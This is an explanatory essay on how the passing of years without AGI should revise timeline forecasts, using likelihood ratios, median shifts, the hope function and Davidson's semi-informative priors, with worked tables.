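People have been predicting human-level AI for decades, and every predicted date that has passed so far was wrong. Many sceptics conclude that short timelines have been tested and have failed. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects technology executives of updating their predictions so that the breakthrough always stays the same number of years away. Ord expects more such criticism in 2027, because *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is widely known and much of the press presented it as a firm prediction.

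The more probability a forecaster put on AGI arriving by a given date, the more strongly a miss counts against the forecast. If someone gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a miss could favor a rival's forecast by as much as 10 to 1. Someone with the same view of where AI is heading but a wider distribution might give AGI a 10% chance by that date, and a miss could then favor a rival's forecast by at most 1.11 to 1.

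Published forecasts differ almost as much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". His company told the White House science office that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt takes that to mean a probability of perhaps 80% that it will be built before January 2029. His own forecast, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%.

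For each forecast, the table shows the most a rival forecast could gain if the date passes without the event. The forecasts concern somewhat different events, and the 95% for Amodei is one reading of "almost certainly".

| Forecast | Probability by the date | Largest possible ratio after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, by the end of 2030 | about 95% | 20 |
| Hypothetical forecaster, by the end of 2027 | 90% | 10 |
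| Anthropic, by January 2029 | about 80% | 5 |
| Greenblatt, by the end of 2028 | just under 30% | 1.4 |
| Kokotajlo, by January 2029 | 28% | 1.39 |
| Ord, within five years | about 20% | 1.25 |

If January 2029 comes without AI at the level of top human experts, that will do more to separate Anthropic's forecast from Kokotajlo's than to separate Kokotajlo's from a sceptic's, even though most people would say that Anthropic and Kokotajlo both have short timelines. The likelihood ratio will be 0.72/0.20, or 3.6 to 1, in favour of Kokotajlo over Anthropic. For a sceptic who thinks such an AI is impossible, the ratio will be 1/0.72, or 1.39 to 1, in the sceptic's favour over Kokotajlo.

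So the objection counts against Anthropic's forecast, if Greenblatt has read it correctly, but hardly against Kokotajlo's. Both are called "short timelines", so it is easy to mistake a failure of one for a failure of the other.

The title of *AI 2027* adds to the confusion because it names a year that was never meant as a deadline. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the authors were highly uncertain about the date when they published the scenario and could not confidently predict a specific year. The AI Futures Project wrote the post partly to correct what it considered substantial errors in recent press reports, including one in The Guardian. According to one of the authors, replying to a comment on Ord's post, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. He had moved to 2028 before they finished, but rewriting a nearly final draft would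 have been a lot of work. The other authors thought 2027 was plausible and close to the most likely year.

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can pass without AGI and still be only weak evidence against the forecast. In the distribution that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the AI will have arrived by then. If it has not, the likelihood ratio against him is at most 1.37. Similarly, the short-timeline forecaster with the rising hazard has a most likely date 2.6 years away, and if it passes without AGI, the ratio favors the long-timeline forecaster by only 1.26 to 1.

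The most likely date is so early because delays can add many years to a forecast, while good luck can remove only a few. Another commenter on Ord's post compares this to planning a project. The best estimate might be six months, including buffers for expected and unexpected delays, while a step-by-step list would come to only four. A detailed scenario resembles the four-month list. Other readers weren't persuaded and argued for a later year in the title, since the public will remember the title and ignore the distribution. That is a fair criticism of the title, but it isn't evidence that the distribution was wrong.

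A forecaster who moves her AGI date back every January can still be scored, because the cumulative likelihood ratio is the product of the yearly ones. Each yearly ratio depends on the probability she gave, at the start of that year, to AGI arriving during it. Suppose she gives a 12.9% chance for the coming year ten times in a row, and AGI never arrives. Her forecasts gave that outcome a probability of 0.871^10, or 25%. Someone who said "never" throughout gave it 100%, so the evidence now favors that forecast over hers by 4 to 1. Moving the date helps her only if her audience forgets the earlier forecasts. Most executives can't be scored this way, because they name a date without giving a probability for it.

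A wide distribution protects a forecaster from a miss, but it does worse than a narrower one if AGI arrives early. In the earlier comparison, one forecaster gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the other, whose forecast was wider, gave it 10%. If AGI has not arrived by then, the ratio is 0.90/0.10, or 9 to 1 in favour of the wider forecast. If it has arrived, the ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of the narrower forecast.

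The long record of failed forecasts is better evidence against confidence than against early dates. If researchers in every decade had said "90% within ten years" and AGI had not come, the next researcher to say 90% on similar grounds would deserve much less than 90% confidence. The same record is weak evidence against someone who says 25%, since three out of four such forecasts should fail anyway. It also counts against a present-day forecaster only to the extent that she reasons as the earlier ones did. An extrapolation from measured coding speed may prove as wrong as a guess made in the 1960s, but the failure of that guess is little evidence that the extrapolation will fail too.

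## How waiting moves a forecaster's own median

After a year without AGI, an onlooker revises how much she trusts each of the two forecasts, and the forecasters have to revise their own dates. If a forecaster learns nothing else during the year, she only has to condition on AGI not having arrived, which means removing the past year's probability and rescaling the rest. This can only move her median later, and how far it moves depends on the shape of her distribution.

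### Finding the new median

Let p be the probability she gave to the year that has just passed. She has 1 − p left, and half of that must lie before her new median, m'. Her original cumulative probability at that date also includes the p she has just removed, so

F(m') = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

If she gave the past year 20%, her new median is her old 60th percentile.

The formula also works for several years at once if p is the total probability she had assigned to those years. Once her 25th percentile passes without AGI, her new median is the old 62.5th percentile. Once her old median passes, it is the old 75th. Published quartiles can therefore show where a forecaster's median would move if she learned only that AGI had not yet arrived. The Metaculus community's median for a general AI system was November 2030, with an upper quartile of October 2036. If November 2030 comes without such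 a system and nothing else has changed the forecasters' minds, their new median will be October 2036.

For a single year there is a handy approximation. The median has to move past an extra p/2 of probability. If f(m) is the density at the old median (the probability per year around that date), this takes about

shift ≈ p / (2f(m))

At the median date m, half the probability remains, so the density f(m) is half the hazard, and 2f(m) equals the hazard. A year without AGI therefore moves the median later by a number of years roughly equal to this year's hazard divided by the hazard the forecaster expects at m. The time remaining until her median shrinks only if she expects the hazard at m to be higher than it is now.

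A uniform distribution is the easiest case to check by hand. Suppose the short-timeline forecaster put 10% on each of the next ten years. After one year without AGI, nine years are left, so her median date moves half a year later, to 5.5 years from the start. Her median wait has fallen from 5 years to 4.5.

If a forecaster with a five-year median assumes a constant hazard, a year without AGI moves her median date exactly one year later. The probability that AGI has not arrived takes five years to halve no matter when she starts counting, so her median is still five years away.

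Because the hazard falls over time, a year without AGI moves her median date two years later. Her chance of getting through the first year was 5/6, so her new median is the point where her survival curve, 5/(5 + t), falls to half of that, or 5/12. This happens at t = 7, so after a year of waiting, her median is six years away instead of five.

With the hazard that starts low and rises, she gave the first year only 2.2%, and the density at her median is about 10% a year. The shift is 0.022/0.20, or 0.11 years, which is about six weeks. (For the long-timeline forecaster with the same kind of curve, it is less than two days.)

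The table shows how many years away the short-timeline forecaster's median is after a given number of years without AGI.

| Shape | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over ten years | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 | no dates left |
| Low, then rising | 5 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Constant hazard | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Falling | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 15 |

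In the second row, the wait shrinks until midway through the fourth year, when it is about 3.5 years, and then grows again. By then her median is past the peak of her hazard, in the long tail she kept for delays she could not foresee.

Someone who knows the shape of a forecaster's distribution can use these figures to check a revision. If the forecaster with the rising hazard moves her median a full year later after the first year without AGI, conditioning on that year explains only six weeks of the move. She must have changed her mind about something else, and it is fair to ask what. For a forecaster with a constant hazard, conditioning explains the whole one-year move.

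The median of a published forecast can move by years just from conditioning on AGI not having arrived. Scott Alexander's 25th percentile was 2027. If that year ends without AGI, his median moves from 2034 to his old 62.5th percentile, which is about 2039 if he spread his probability evenly between 2034 and his 75th percentile, 2045. Two years without AGI would have added about five years to his median. This shift follows from the forecast he already published, though many readers would take it for a loss of confidence in that forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo gave an AI that matches top human experts a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029 and a 63% chance by January 2033. If January 2029 passes without such an AI, his median moves from 2030 to his old 64th percentile, early 2033.

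### Hope for the next year and hope for ever

All the curves so far assume that AGI will arrive eventually. A forecaster who gives some probability to "never" also has to revise her probability that AGI will arrive at all, and this can fall while her probability for the coming year rises.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explain this with the example of searching a desk for a letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put the letter in the desk and a 20% chance that the assistant left it somewhere else. The desk has eight drawers, and if the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one at a time and doesn't find it.

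Write n for the number of drawers, L₀ for the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, and i for the number of drawers she has found empty. The letter could be in one of the drawers she has not opened, which had an initial probability of L₀(n − i)/n, or outside the desk, which had 1 − L₀. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is in the desk is the first of these divided by their sum. This simplifies to

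L(i) = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

The remaining drawers are equally likely, so the chance that the letter is in the next one is L(i) divided by n − i:

h(i) = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

Each empty drawer lowers L, the chance that the letter is in the desk, and raises h, the chance that it is in the next drawer. L starts at 80% and falls to 78% after one empty drawer, 67% after four and 33% after seven. Over the same steps, h rises from 10% to 11%, 17% and 33%. The two are equal after seven because only one drawer is left.

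One of the students Falk and her colleagues tested found a shortcut that makes this almost obvious. The shortcut treats the letter as equally likely to be in any of ten places, eight of them desk drawers and two elsewhere. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places remain. Four are in the desk, so the chance that the letter is there is 4/6, and the chance for any one remaining drawer is 1/6.

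In the best everyday example from Falk and colleagues, a geneticist's dean had said he might telephone between ten and eleven. The geneticist was putting flies to sleep in batches to examine them, and an interruption would have let them wake up and fly away. By half past ten he thought the dean less likely to call at all, but he was more nervous about starting another batch. Falk and colleagues point out that both reactions were right.

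For AGI, each year corresponds to a drawer, L is the chance that AGI ever arrives, and h is the hazard. Suppose the short-timeline forecaster gives "never" 20% and spreads the other 80% evenly over ten years, so the first year gets 8%. After five years without AGI, her chance for the next year is 13%, and her chance that AGI will ever arrive has fallen to 67%. If she had given "never" 0%, she would be like Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that a pearl is hidden in one of six plaster busts. Each empty bust he smashes leaves him just as certain that the pearl exists and raises his chance for the next one, which reaches 100% at the sixth.

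Her hazard rises because she rules out years one by one and has fewer left. A constant hazard instead resembles a search by someone who forgets which drawers she has opened, or by the drunk man in another of the paper's examples, who keeps retrying keys that have already failed. Such a search never runs out of places, so failures only make it more likely that there is nothing to find, and both hopes fall.

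The table compares the two cases. In both, the forecaster assigns a 20% chance that AGI never arrives and has a conditional median of five years. The median dates are unconditional and measured from the start.

| Years without AGI | Even: AGI ever | Even: next year | Even: median | Constant: AGI ever | Constant: next year | Constant: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% | year 6.3 | 80% | 10% | year 7.1 |
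| 5 | 67% | 13% | year 8.8 | 67% | 9% | year 15 |
| 7 | 55% | 18% | year 9.8 | 60% | 8% | year 20 |
| 9 | 29% | 29% | none | 53% | 7% | year 29 |

The constant-hazard forecaster's median would stay five years away indefinitely if she were certain that AGI would eventually arrive. If she starts with a 20% chance that it never will, her median is seven years away at first, ten years away after five years without AGI, and twenty years away after nine. After ten years, her chance that AGI will ever arrive has fallen to 50%, and from then on she has no unconditional median.

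The forecaster with the even spread loses her median more abruptly. It moves half a year later each year until it reaches the end of her range after seven and a half years, and immediately after that she no longer has one. At that point she gives AGI a higher chance of arriving in the coming year than ever before, but a reader who followed only her median would think she had given up on it.

### A century without AI

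The essayist Gwern applied the hope function to AI in 2011, in the LessWrong thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, and again in *Charity is not about Helping*, an essay about volunteer computing. He assumed a 90% chance that AI is possible. He also assumed that, if it is possible, it would arrive between 2000 and 2100, with every year equally likely. This is the same as the desk problem with a hundred drawers and L₀ = 0.9.

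After fifty years without AI, the forecaster still gives it an 82% chance of being possible, and after ninety years she gives it 47%. Most of the decline comes at the very end, when her estimate falls to 15% after ninety-eight years and 8% after ninety-nine.

The slow start is easier to understand in odds. She begins at 9 to 1 in favour of AI being possible. Fifty years without AI had a 50% chance if AI is possible and was certain if it is not, so it halves her odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Ninety years without AI had only a 10% chance if AI is possible, so it cuts her original odds to 0.9 to 1.

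Gwern meant this as a reply to critics who treated the enthusiasts' failed early predictions as a reason to stop believing in AI at all.

An even spread over a century is a strange belief, though, because it makes AI no more likely in 2060 than in 2010 and rules it out after 2100. People replying in the same thread tried other curves but kept the 90%. Two were bell curves centred on 2050, with standard deviations of 10 and 17 years. The wider one roughly matched a survey in which the median answers were a 10% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2050. Another reply modelled AI as the result of several successive breakthroughs, each with its own constant hazard. The total wait in that model averages fifty years from 2000.

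The table gives the probability that AI is possible if it has not arrived by the date shown.

| No AI by | Even spread | Narrow bell curve | Wide bell curve | One breakthrough | Five breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 89% | 90% | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| 2030 | 86% | 90% | 89% | 83% | 88% |
| 2050 | 82% | 82% | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| 2070 | 73% | 17% | 52% | 69% | 61% |
| 2099 | 8% | 0.03% | 2% | 55% | 22% |

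The curves barely differ up to 2050. Three of them agree exactly in that year because it is their conditional median, and passing the conditional median halves the odds that AI is possible, whatever the curve's shape. After that they separate quickly. By 2070, someone with the narrow bell curve has nearly concluded that AI is impossible, because she was nearly sure that it would come within twenty years of 2050 if it came at all. Someone waiting for a single breakthrough still thinks in 2099 that AI is more likely than not to be possible.

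So Gwern's reassuring argument applies to a forecaster who is early in a wide range, but not to one with a narrow range that is nearly over.

The person who began the thread expected his estimate of the chance of an AI takeoff within the next ten years to rise each decade as technology improved, and he asked whether further waiting should ever lower it. On the five-breakthrough curve, it eventually should. In 2000 the chance of AI in the following decade was about 0.3%, because five breakthroughs in ten years would have been very unlikely. If AI keeps failing to arrive, the chance for the coming decade rises to about 29% in the mid-2050s, then falls to about 10% by 2100. It rises at first mainly because more of the breakthroughs have probably happened, and falls once the growing suspicion that AI is impossible outweighs that effect.

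The estimate falls from the start if she thinks AI needs a single breakthrough, and keeps rising until only the last decade is left if she assumes an even spread. So whether there is a turning point depends on what she thinks is still needed to reach AI.

Another commenter said that if fifty years passed without human-like AI, and no collapse of civilisation explained the delay, he would start to take seriously people like Roger Penrose, the physicist who doubts that ordinary computation can reproduce human thought. Under the five curves, the chance that AI is possible would still be between 55% and 78% in 2061, fifty years after the thread, so the wait alone would be reason to consider Penrose's view but not to accept it.

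### Always twenty years away

An old complaint about AI forecasts is that they always put AGI twenty years away. The uncharitable explanation is that twenty years is convenient for researchers, because it is soon enough to make their work seem important and late enough that nobody will hold them to the date during their careers.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the complaint on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made from 1950 onwards. They reduced each prediction to a single year, and 34 of the 95 (36%) were for 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They called this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected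 death.

The paper also claimed, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, which would suggest that expertise adds nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison used the wrong spreadsheet column. That column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the data meant.

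The predicted dates still clustered. Armstrong re-sorted the predictors into four groups and sent Grace the results. Overall, 36% of predictions gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

This cluster is weak evidence of bad faith. Armstrong's method may have created part of it. When a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, and he had to judge whether a phrase like "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. If he treated it as a range, it became fifteen years, and "within fifty years" became twenty-five, so vague predictions could end up in the cluster. People who expect AI in a century may also be less inclined to publish a date. Most of the predictions come from different people, so the cluster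 does not show that any forecaster kept moving their own date.

A forecaster can honestly keep moving her median date for AGI later. Suppose she gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, which puts her median twenty years away. After ten years without AGI, her median will still be twenty years away, so the date will have moved ten years later, as the rules of probability require.

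A forecaster whose median always stays twenty years away still builds up a poor record, but slowly. Every twenty years without AGI halves the probability that her forecasts gave to what has happened. If she and her successors had said "twenty years" from the Dartmouth conference of 1956 until 2026, their forecasts would have given the absence of AGI over those seventy years a probability of 2^(−70/20), or about 9%. The evidence would favor someone who said "never" throughout by about 11 to 1. A forecaster with a short timeline would build up a poor record much sooner, since ten years of saying "five years" gives a decade without AGI only a 25% chance, compared with 71% for ten years of saying "twenty years".

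A forecaster who conditions on each year without AGI will keep her median a fixed number of years away only if she is sure of her hazard. If she is unsure, each such year should lower her estimate of the hazard, as in Davidson's generalisation of Laplace's rule, and her median date should move later by more than a year per year. If she had started in 1956 with the falling hazard and a median twenty years away, her median would have been forty years away by 1976 and ninety by 2026. For it to be still only twenty years away in 2026, she would have needed enough encouraging evidence about AI to offset the seventy years that waiting had added.

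## Whether the two distributions ever converge

With constant hazards, the two forecasts never converge, even though both forecasters revise their dates every year. After twenty years without AGI, the short-timeline forecaster's median is still five years away and the long-timeline forecaster's is still twenty-five. An onlooker who began undecided between them is by then about 90% confident that the long-timeline forecaster is right, but neither forecaster has changed her estimate of the hazard, because each was certain of it from the start.

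Asking whether two forecasters will converge can mean asking whether an onlooker will come to favour one of them, whether the two will come to expect similar waits, or whether one will adopt the other's model. If both forecasters assume constant hazards, only the onlooker's view changes as years pass without AGI.

### The gap between two forecasts

Two forecasters may give different chances of AGI arriving within a given time, such as the next ten years. The gap between their forecasts is the largest difference between those chances for any length of time. It is 0 for identical forecasts and 1 for total disagreement.

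With constant hazards, the difference for a wait of u years is

2^(−u/25) − 2^(−u/5)

The gap between the two forecasters' cumulative probabilities is largest about 14.5 years after the forecast date, when the short-timeline forecaster gives AGI an 86.6% chance of having arrived and the long-timeline forecaster gives it 33.1%, a difference of about 0.53. Because each forecaster assumes a constant hazard, their distributions over the remaining wait don't change as years pass without AGI. The largest gap is therefore still about 0.53 after ten years without AGI, or after a thousand.

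With the falling hazard, the two medians also stay twenty years apart. After n years without AGI, they are 5 + n and 25 + n years away. But waits of 90 and 110 years are much more alike than waits of 5 and 25, and the gap reflects this:

gap = (√(25 + n) − √(5 + n)) / (√(25 + n) + √(5 + n))

It starts at 0.38, halves in about 12 years and reaches 0.05 after about 85.

The table gives the gap for all three shapes, with the likelihood ratio in favour of the long-timeline forecaster after fifty years.

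| Shape | Gap at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Ratio after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 256 |
| Low, then rising | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.33 | about 110 |
| Falling | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 3.7 |

The forecasters who come closest to agreeing are the hardest for an onlooker to tell apart. For the same reason, the ratio for the falling hazard cannot exceed 5.

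### Learning the hazard by waiting

A forecaster with the falling hazard spreads her belief over the possible values of p, the fixed but unknown yearly chance of AGI. After each year without AGI, she multiplies her weight on each value by 1 − p, the chance of such a year if that value is correct. Before she rescales the weights to sum to 1, a value of 50% loses half its weight in a year, while a value of 1% loses a hundredth.

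At the start, the short-timeline forecaster thinks it 59% likely that p, the yearly chance of AGI, is above 10%. After twenty years without AGI, she thinks it only 7% likely. The chance she gives AGI in the coming year is the average of p, weighted by how likely she thinks each value is, and it has fallen from 1 in 6 to 1 in 26.

With Laplace's even spread over p, this average is 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. This is the fraction of trials that succeeded if the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the n real trials.

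Davidson generalises the rule by changing the imaginary record. The successes in this record are called virtual successes, and dividing their number by the number of imaginary trials gives the first-trial probability, the chance of AGI in the first year of trying. The short-timeline forecaster behaves as if she had seen one success in 6 trials, and the long-timeline forecaster as if she had seen one in 26. After 100 real failures, their records contain one success in 106 trials and one in 126. These rates are close because both records consist mostly of the same 100 failures.

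The two forecasters' beliefs change in the same way, but the short-timeline forecaster is twenty years behind. After twenty years without AGI, she believes exactly what the long-timeline forecaster believed at the start. By then the long-timeline forecaster has also updated on those twenty years, so her timeline is still longer. The two never converge completely, although the twenty-year lag matters less and less as the wait gets longer.

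The same failures move an optimist further than a pessimist. In one of Davidson's examples, a traveller in an unfamiliar country sees no rain for ten days. If she gave rain a 1 in 2 chance on the first day, she should now give it 1 in 12. If she gave it 1 in 50, she should now give it 1 in 60. The ten dry days reduce the gap between the two estimates from a factor of 25 to a factor of 5.

How fast a forecaster learns depends on the number of virtual successes, v. If her first-trial probability is 1/N, her chance for the coming year after n failures is

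1 / (N + n/v)

A larger v means that a forecaster was surer of her starting figure, so the same failures lower her estimate less. *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* gives the example of a forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 and sees 100 failures. Her estimate drops to 1 in 200 with one virtual success (v = 1), but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

Davidson chose v, the number of virtual successes, by asking which revisions seem reasonable. With v at 0.1, fifty failures would take a forecaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 600. He thinks this drop is far too large, since fifty failures are not very surprising at 1 in 100. With v at ten, he thinks the drop is too small, because a hundred failures in a row would have only a 37% chance if p were 1 in 100. He prefers a value between 0.5 and 1. This is a judgement about how uncertain people should have been in 1956, and someone with better reasons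 for a starting figure could fairly use a higher value.

The choice of v, the number of virtual successes, largely decides whether two forecasters converge. Suppose the invented forecasters kept their first-trial probabilities of 1/6 and 1/26 but had ten virtual successes each. After 100 years without AGI, they would put the chance of AGI in the next year at 1 in 16 and 1 in 36, still more than a factor of two apart. The onlooker could get much stronger evidence about which forecaster to believe, because the ceiling on the likelihood ratio would rise from 5 to about five million. As v grows without limit, the hazard approaches a constant and the forecasters stop converging.

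### Failure since 1956 and the chance of AGI by 2036

Someone who cannot choose between two first-trial probabilities can give weight to both and update the weights after each trial without AGI. Davidson works through an example with probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, giving them equal weight in 1956 and assuming one virtual success for each. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

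By 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of 64 in a row is 99/163, or 61%, starting from 1/100, and 999/1063, or 94%, starting from 1/1000. The likelihood ratio is 1.55 in favour of 1/1000, so the weights move from 50% each to 39% on 1/100 and 61% on 1/1000. With the weights still at 50% each, the forecaster would give AGI a 5.2% chance of arriving by 2036. The new weights lower this to 4.4%.

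Sixty-four years without AGI barely distinguish between two starting points a factor of ten apart, and they do not change either forecast much. In 1956, a forecaster who started from 1/100 would have given AGI a 14% chance of arriving in the next sixteen years. In 2020, she gives it 8.9% for the sixteen years to 2036. A forecaster who started from 1/1000 goes from 1.6% to 1.5%. Most of the difference between 8.9% and 1.5% comes from the starting points.

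Davidson concludes that the failure to develop AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low chance of AGI by 2036. In his framework, a chance below about 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. In 2021, his central estimate was about 8%, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%. He based the central estimate partly on counting trials in research inputs instead of years.

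(His best guess for the first-trial probability was about 1/300. *Grokking* gives it as 4%, but that is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.)

The conclusion applies only to people who rely solely on the record of failure and some comparisons with other technologies. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI is to AGI, which many forecasters consider the most important evidence. He noted that this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems in 2021 were far less capable than AGI. A sceptic who thinks she can estimate how far AI is from AGI could therefore reach a much lower probability without contradicting him, and someone impressed by recent progress could reach a much higher one.

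The forecasters' order can also reverse. The table shows Davidson's results for forecasters who are certain AGI is possible and for those who initially gave a 20% chance that it is impossible.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, if certain it is possible | AGI by 2036, with 20% on "impossible" | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
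| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |

Among the forecasters who allowed that AGI might be impossible, the one who started with the highest first-trial probability, 1/10, gives AGI by 2036 a lower chance than the one who started at 1/50. She had expected AGI so soon that, after 64 years without it, she concluded it was probably impossible. Davidson finds this result implausible and considers it a strong reason to choose a first-trial probability below 1/20.

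One academic who reviewed the report objected to combining all these possibilities into one probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, but a person should be much less confident about the second coin. The reviewer thought averaging over rival first-trial probabilities hides the same difference. He would have kept the separate probability distributions, with a weight on each, and used a decision rule that accounts for the lack of confidence.

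The number of virtual successes reflects how confident each forecaster was, since it determines how fast she changes her mind. But a reader who sees only "8% by 2036" cannot tell whether another ten years without AGI would halve that figure or hardly change it, so the objection seems right in that respect. Still, the single probability is enough for someone who has to decide today and only wants to maximise expected benefit.

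The reviewer also worried that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster should recalculate her inputs after each one. Davidson had tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence, each of unknown difficulty. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI is very low in the early decades, then rises to a peak and slowly declines. When he set a sequential model and the simple model to give the same chance of AGI within 100 years, their yearly chances agreed to within a factor of about two after fifty years.

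This apparent convergence between two quite different views of AI depends on the forecaster not knowing how many steps remain. If she knows only that AGI has not arrived, she must allow that just one step may be left. If she has watched the field and counted two steps left, her forecast can stay far from the simple model's for much longer.

### A hazard that peaks and then falls

Forecasters can also converge without learning anything about how hard AGI is. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid growth in computing power gives AI companies a good chance of reaching AGI within five years. She expects growth to slow after that because companies will run out of money, chips or electricity. She puts the hazard at 8%, 12%, 15%, 15% and 10% over the five years, and at 3% in every year after that.

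Her chance of getting through the first five years without AGI is 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 52.6%. The hazard is 3% a year after that, so the chance falls to 50% in another 1.7 years, and her median is 6.7 years from the start. If the five years pass without AGI, her median is then about 23 years away, or nearly 28 years from the start.

The table compares her with the long-timeline forecaster, who has a constant hazard of 2.7%. The ratio is the cumulative evidence in the long-timeline forecaster's favour.

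| Years without AGI | Her chance for the next year | Her median, in years from the start | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 7 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 1 | 12% | 9 | 0.32 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 15% | 14 | 0.27 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 15% | 19 | 0.18 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 10% | 24 | 0.07 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 3% | 28 | 0.03 | 1.65 |

After five years without AGI, her median has moved 21 years later and her forecast is almost identical to the long-timeline forecaster's. Yet the likelihood ratio of 1.65 would raise an undecided onlooker's confidence in the long-timeline forecast only from 50% to 62%. The evidence against the short-timeline forecaster with a constant hazard would be slightly stronger, a ratio of 1.74, but her forecast would not move any closer to the long-timeline forecaster's.

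This forecaster always planned to say 3% a year if the first five years passed without AGI, and she gave that a 53% chance of happening. Someone who saw only her two medians, 7 years and then 28, would probably think that she had been badly wrong and had conceded. She now agrees with the long-timeline forecaster about the future, but she can still believe that AGI had a 47% chance of arriving in those five years, and the two still disagree about that.

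This forecaster is unusually sure of when the growth will slow. If the companies found more money and the boom lasted ten years, she would have good reason to keep her hazard high for longer, and the gap would widen again. A more realistic forecaster would spread her probability of a slowdown over many dates, so her hazard would fall more gradually and her median would move less abruptly. The long right tail in the AI Futures Project's forecasts is a milder version of the same feature.

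### When each forecaster allows for the other's model

The forecasters with constant hazards never converge because each is completely certain of her own model. Few people would defend such certainty. Suppose instead that each assigns 90% probability to her own model and 10% to the other forecaster's.

The short-timeline forecaster now starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of her own hazard of 12.9%. Each year without AGI divides those odds by 1.117, the same likelihood ratio that moves the onlooker. She reaches even odds when the cumulative ratio is 9:

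t = log2(9) / 0.16 ≈ 20 years

The long-timeline forecaster starts with the opposite odds, and the same twenty years increase her confidence in her own model from 90% to 99%.

At any time, the gap between the two distributions is 0.53 times the difference between the weights the forecasters give to the long-timeline model. It starts at 0.8 × 0.53, or 0.43, and shrinks as the short-timeline forecaster gives that model more weight.

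| Years without AGI | Short-timeline forecaster's weight on the long-timeline model | Her median wait | Long-timeline forecaster's median wait | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6 years | 22 years | 0.43 |
| 10 | 25% | 7 years | 24 years | 0.38 |
| 20 | 51% | 10 years | 25 years | 0.26 |
| 30 | 76% | 17 years | 25 years | 0.13 |
| 40 | 90% | 22 years | 25 years | 0.05 |
| 50 | 97% | 24 years | 25 years | 0.02 |

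In this case, nearly all the movement is by the short-timeline forecaster, who gradually adopts the other forecaster's model. Her forecast dates change slowly, though. After twenty years without AGI, she thinks the other model is slightly more likely than her own, but her median wait is still only ten years, because nearly half her belief remains on a model that makes AGI likely very soon.

The wait depends on how much weight she gave the other model at the start. If she gave it 1% instead of 10%, she would need 41 years to reach even odds, and with 0.1% she would need 62. If she gave it no weight, no number of years without AGI could change her mind.

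When the forecasters give some weight to each other's models, it also becomes harder for an onlooker to tell which of them forecasts better. After twenty years without AGI, the likelihood ratio between these mixed forecasts is 4.6 in favor of the long-timeline forecaster, half the 9.2 between the pure ones. The mixed ratio can never exceed 9, because the long-timeline forecaster gave the long-timeline model a 90% chance of being right and the short-timeline forecaster gave it at least 10%.

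### The merging theorem

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result about when people with different beliefs come to agree. *Understanding the merging of opinions with increasing*, a LessWrong post, illustrates it with Ann and Bob, who start with different beliefs about an endless series of coin tosses and watch the same tosses. Under certain conditions, their predictions about all the remaining tosses eventually agree.

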